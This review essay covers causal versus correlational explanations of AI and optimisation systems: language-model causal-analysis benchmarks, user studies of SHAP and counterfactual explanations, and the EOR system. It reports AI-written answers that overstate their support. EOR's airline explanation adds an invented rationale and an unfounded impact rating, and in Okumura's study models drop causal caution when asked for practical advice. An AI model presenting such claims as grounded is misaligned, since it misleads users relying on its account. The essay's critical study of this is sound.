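Several recent systems use language models to do the analyst's work. In *Causal-Copilot*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe one that chooses among more than 20 causal methods, runs them and writes a report. They scored its causal graphs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the true graph. On simple simulated data it scored 0.90, slightly below two standard algorithms at 0.92. It outperformed them on harder data, but its own scores fell to 0.69, 0.65 and 0.45 on simulations designed to resemble clinical, financial and social-network data. Its sample report on real earthquake records includes a causal link from year to month, which an expert would delete, and another from month to earthquake strength.

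According to *CauSciBench*, a 2026 benchmark that tested seven leading models on more than 300 questions, the main difficulty in such analyses was choosing a suitable method, and the models often chose one that measures only correlation.

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) examined 426 analyses written by language models whose code ran without errors. Of these, 15.5% still failed because they gave no usable estimate or one that was more than 50% off. With a stricter limit of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%. In a separate test, models first had to choose a study design. Replacing their design with a reference design raised the share of correct results from 15.0% to 51.5%. The reference design also specified technical details such as how to calculate the standard error, so not all of the gain came from better causal reasoning. The models included older ones such as GPT-4o, and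 newer ones may do better.

An analyst also has to recognise when the data can't answer the question. In one *CausalDS* scenario, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while an unrecorded property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. Without further assumptions, nobody can calculate the average effect of irrigation on erosion. Leban and colleagues found that all 12 models they tested could read the causal graph from a story, but that the most common reasoning error was treating an unidentifiable effect as identifiable. Models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

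Software that can run experiments may find a remedy without understanding the cause. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave language models up to 15 experiments to repair a simulated production system with about 25 controls. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so background knowledge helped little.

| Method | Systems repaired |
|---|---|
| Best language model (GPT-6 Astra) | 53% |
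| Rank controls by correlation, then test them | 51% |
| Causal discovery, then the same tests | 46% |

Correlations were good enough for choosing what to test, because the experiments then exposed many of the misleading ones. But across all 12 language models, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct causal account, so a manager who sees that a repair worked still has little reason to trust the explanation. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes contributed to the problem.

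### Explanations without a complete causal model

An analyst can often answer a question without knowing every arrow. Reisach and colleagues note that estimating the effects of interventions requires only a valid causal order. The analyst can let every earlier variable affect every later one, and with enough data the estimated strength of the unnecessary arrows will be close to zero. In the shop, someone who knows that the owner's schedule comes first can estimate the effect of a promotion without knowing whether visits also affect demand. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues similarly require only ordered groups of features. Hidden common causes remain a problem even when the order is correct.

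Another option is to report a range. Suppose a firm sent an offer to half of its customers, without choosing them at random. Of those who got it, 60% bought something, compared with 40% of the rest. If everyone had received the offer, at least 30% of all customers would have bought, because that many received it and bought. At most 80% would have, if everyone in the other half had bought too. By the same reasoning, between 20% and 70% would have bought if nobody had received it. The effect of the offer on sales is therefore somewhere between −40 and +60 percentage points. A range calculated this way, with no causal assumptions, always includes zero, so the firm needs further knowledge even to tell whether the offer helps.

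Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose loyal customers were more likely both to get the offer and to buy. If loyalty raises the chance of buying by the same amount with or without the offer, then:

false effect = (increase in buying due to loyalty) × (difference in the share of loyal customers)

To account for the whole 20-point gap, loyalty might have to raise the chance of buying by 50 points and be 40 points more common among those who got the offer. A manager who knows how the firm chose the recipients can judge whether that is plausible. Buijsman mentions a simpler check, adding a random, irrelevant cause to the graph to see whether the estimate changes when it shouldn't. Passing that check doesn't rule out a real but unrecorded confounder.

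The analyst can also work out the answer under every graph that fits the records. For the shop, a promotion would have sold the leftover stock under two of the three graphs, while buying clicks would have sold it under only one. Starting promotions in randomly chosen weeks would show whether they raise demand, and buying clicks in randomly chosen weeks would show whether a busy website triggers promotions.

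Finally, the owner can limit the explanation to the software. The shop ordered two pallets because the visit count was between 76 and 200. This explanation is true under all three graphs, but it doesn't identify what would have sold the other 40 units.

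## How explanations are put to users and what tests with people show

The shop's owner asks why the software ordered two pallets. "Because the visit count was between 76 and 200" is a correct answer, but it may not be what the owner wanted to know. The owner may have expected one pallet and want to know why the software ordered a second, or have expected three and want to know why it didn't order a third. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the expected alternative a foil, and calls an explanation contrastive if it compares what happened with a foil.

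Miller's review of research in philosophy and psychology also found that people rarely want a complete list of causes. They expect the one or two that matter to them, and they find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite probabilities. Whoever explains a decision therefore has to identify its causes and then choose which ones to mention.

*Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery driver who expects Route A and gets Route B. "Route A has roadworks today" is enough for the driver, who doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. But a short answer can mislead if it leaves out a second obstacle, as when the lorry and the storeroom both limited the shop's order.

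### Taking a feature score for a cause in the world

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) argue that feature-based explanations imply causation because they take the form "because X = x, therefore Y = y". In one of their examples, a chart shows that being over 56 raised a jobseeker's predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The chart describes the algorithm's output, but an employment counsellor could easily conclude that age itself keeps people out of work.

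In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, some participants assumed that importance scores were causal. Participants were also likely to pick the most important features as the ones to act on. These findings are qualitative, so they show that people misread the scores in this way, but not how often.

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports a controlled test that used counterfactual explanations instead of scores. Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned this too, and also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that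 the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

All participants rated how well each factor predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it, for example by buying a plant. People who saw the explanations gave stronger recommendations than the other two groups. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors than the group that saw only the AI's prediction did. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what would raise Tom's salary without changing beliefs about how well the factors predict it.

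A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note that AI systems learn correlations and that a correlated factor does not necessarily cause a higher salary. Among people who saw the explanations, the note lowered their recommendations to about the same level as those of people who saw only the prediction. The note had its own page, and participants saw a reminder before answering, so small print on a dashboard might have less effect. The recommendations were also hypothetical, and the effect in the first experiment was small.

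### Counsellors in six job centres

Wan and colleagues expected counsellors at a European public employment agency to feel more confident when an explanation matched what they already believed, and tested this between October 2019 and June 2020. An algorithm rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors in three job centres saw the rating and the six features with the largest SHAP scores, while those in three others saw only the rating. Every counsellor then made a final assessment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

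The researchers compared cases where at least four of the six features matched the counsellors' own apparent reasons with cases where none did. Showing the scores widened the difference in confidence between these cases by 0.28 points. When the comparison group also included cases with one or two matches, the effect shrank to 0.03 points.

The results fit the theory, but they don't show that counsellors misread the scores as causes. People may feel more confident simply because they see familiar features. The researchers identified the counsellors' "strong causes" by using a regression to find the features that best predicted their assessments, which treats a correlation as a cause. The significance test probably overstates the certainty because it treated individual cases as the units, although the researchers had assigned whole job centres. The study did not measure whether the assessments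 became less accurate.

### Working with a causal graph

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) gave people a causal graph to experiment with. Each variable has a dial, and arrows show which variables affect which. In the housing example, a district's industrialisation affects its property tax, which affects house prices. If the user intervenes by setting the property tax directly, the arrows into it fade, because industrialisation can no longer change it.

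Eighteen people aged 19 to 35, none with expertise in machine learning, tried a simplified version. They had to reach a target, such as lowering a house's predicted price from $35,000 to $25,000, while keeping the changes as few and as small as possible. Each person used the causal graph and an interface with input boxes and SHAP charts, one with a housing dataset and the other with a diabetes dataset.

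| Average per participant | SHAP charts | Causal graph | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables that had no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Changes to all variables | 12.74 | 10.21 | No |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.34 | 6.11 | Yes |

With the graph, people made 47% fewer pointless changes. But they experimented more with the variables that mattered, so they did not reach the target faster or with significantly fewer changes overall. Their trust in the system did not improve either.

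Some participants kept changing variables whose SHAP score was zero because they reasonably suspected indirect effects, which a standard SHAP score leaves out. In this task, however, the variables later in the chain already had fixed values, so no indirect effects were possible. The faded arrows showed this more clearly than a zero on a chart.

Both interfaces used the same causal model to make predictions, so the study compared two ways of presenting a model, one more interactive than the other. It did not compare a causal model with a correlational one. Success also meant reaching the target in the software, so participants could have done just as well with a graph that had a wrong arrow. Hoque and Mueller limit their graphs to about seven variables and acknowledge that hundreds could overwhelm users.

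### What optimisation practitioners need

Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people, six of them PhD students, who had built optimisation models for real projects in fields such as logistics, healthcare and manufacturing. They mostly described conversations and work with data. They checked a model by looking at its solutions and showing them to people who knew the job, often as a picture or a sample timetable. One said that "99% of the time" the customer then noticed that something was missing from the model.

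The shadow prices and counterfactuals described in earlier sections can only involve constraints that somebody has written into the model. If nobody told the modeller that a depot closes at noon, no explanation of the solver's choice will mention it, but a planner who looks at the schedule may spot the problem at once.

The developers also wanted to ask "what happens to Y if I change X?" and get a quick answer. One described trying to find out which combination of data and constraints caused a counterintuitive solution. These are system-level causal questions that one can answer by rerunning the solver.

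The interviews included people who build models but not people affected by the decisions. Aydın and colleagues distinguish four roles, each with its own questions. The last column of the table relates their examples to the methods described earlier.

| Role | Example question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Which constraints bind? | Shadow prices or reruns |
| Operator, such as a dispatcher | Will this route fail if traffic increases by 15%? | A rerun with longer travel times |
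| Affected person, such as a patient | What would change the date of my surgery? | A counterfactual that somebody can bring about |
| Oversight body | Does the solution discriminate against protected groups? | Reruns, and a causal check on the input data |

They argue that shadow prices are useful to analysts but do little to explain to a nurse why she got a particular shift. They call on operations researchers to work with behavioural scientists and the people affected, and to treat explanation as part of designing a model instead of adding it afterwards. Their argument is conceptual, and they present no user data of their own.

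### Answers written by language models

Language models now let people ask such questions in ordinary words. OptiGuide, an early system for supply chains, answers simple what-if questions. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a competitor, Explainable Operations Research (EOR), which can also handle more complex changes, such as deleting or combining constraints.

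In EOR, a language model edits the optimisation program's code to match the question. A checking step looks for errors and unsafe code, and sends faulty code back for correction. A conventional solver then runs the new program, and the language model describes how the result differs from the original.

In their example, an airline asks what would happen if it used at most 15 aircraft of type A and 30 of type B. The minimum cost rises from $200,000 to $215,000. The written answer mixes this result with claims from elsewhere:

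| Claim in the answer | Do the two solver runs support it? |
|---|---|
| The new limits raise the minimum cost by $15,000 | Yes, within the model |
| The limits may reflect maintenance or cost considerations | No, the question gave no reason for them |
| The impact is about 8 on a scale of 1 to 10 | No, neither run produces a rating |

Even the supported claim applies only to the two limits together. The whole increase might come from the limit on type A. To test this, the software would have to solve the program with each limit on its own.

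The answer supports its rating with a measure of how much the program changed. EOR represents each version of the program as a graph and counts the differences between the graphs. But a count of edits does not measure their effect. In the shop's week with a forecast of 104 units, cutting the lorry's capacity from three pallets to two reduces the order, while cutting the storeroom's from four to three leaves it the same, even though each edit changes just one number.

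Zhang and colleagues tested the systems on 30 problems with ten questions each, counting an answer as correct if the edited program gave the right optimisation result. These are the results with GPT-4-Turbo, the most accurate of the four language models they tried with EOR:

| System | Without a worked example | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 63.00% | 88.00% |
| OptiGuide | 30.33% | 69.33% |
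| EOR | 88.33% | 95.33% |

All four models were versions of GPT-4, so current models would probably do better. OptiGuide's low scores come from a competitor's benchmark, which included kinds of change that the competitor acknowledges OptiGuide was not built to handle. Even at EOR's best score, 14 of the 300 edited programs gave a wrong result. A user who reads only the explanation may not notice such an error, because the explanation can be just as fluent when the program is wrong.

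Experts also scored how well each explanation accounted for the results, without knowing which system had written it. When given a worked example, EOR averaged 9.35 out of 10, OptiGuide 7.61 and the language model alone 6.90. These scores cover only cases in which the program was correct. The criteria for a good explanation include a rationale for changing the constraints, so a guess about the airline's motives could raise a score.

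In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people fill gaps in an explanation with assumptions, and often understand software by imagining a person in its place. They cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which this tendency was stronger when the explanation was in natural language. A reader of the airline's answer might therefore assume that the solver had considered maintenance, when it had only received two new limits.

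Language models are also less likely to note that evidence of causation is lacking when people want practical advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, business scenarios with a correlation but too little evidence of causation. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, 92% to 100% of answers noted this problem, compared with 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. Of the answers to practical prompts that requested a recommendation or a rationale, only one in 200 was suitably cautious.

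A single follow-up request to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the caution back in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently detect the problem, but their answers usually omitted it without such a prompt. These scenarios did not involve a solver, but the same omission could occur in a system like EOR if the airline then asked what to do. A safer design would display the edit and the two solver results separately from the language model's comments, so that users can tell them apart.

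### Measuring the quality of decisions

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations helped more than no explanation but no more than causal ones, even though people found the counterfactual ones more satisfying and trusted them more. Both kinds of explanation were about the software, so the study did not test whether people understood the world any better. The motorway study by Nashed and colleagues measured only which explanations people preferred.

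*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) measured people's decisions. Feature attributions helped people only marginally with the task, and in some cases led to worse decisions. But the study did not include a causal explanation for comparison.

None of these studies tests whether users make better decisions with causal than with correlational explanations of a complete pipeline, from forecast to optimised decision. The case for causal explanations in such systems therefore rests on logic, simulations and partial tests with people. Aydın and colleagues call for behavioural measures, such as how often people detect a flawed recommendation, and for tests in realistic settings.

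A simulated version of the shop would be enough for a first test. One group of participants would see the SHAP scores, which are 20 for visits and 0 for the promotion. Another would see a diagram in which promotions raise both visits and demand. Everyone would choose whether to buy clicks, run a promotion or do nothing, and the researchers would compare the resulting sales and leftover stock. A further group should receive a diagram with a wrong arrow, because a real owner's diagram might also be wrong.
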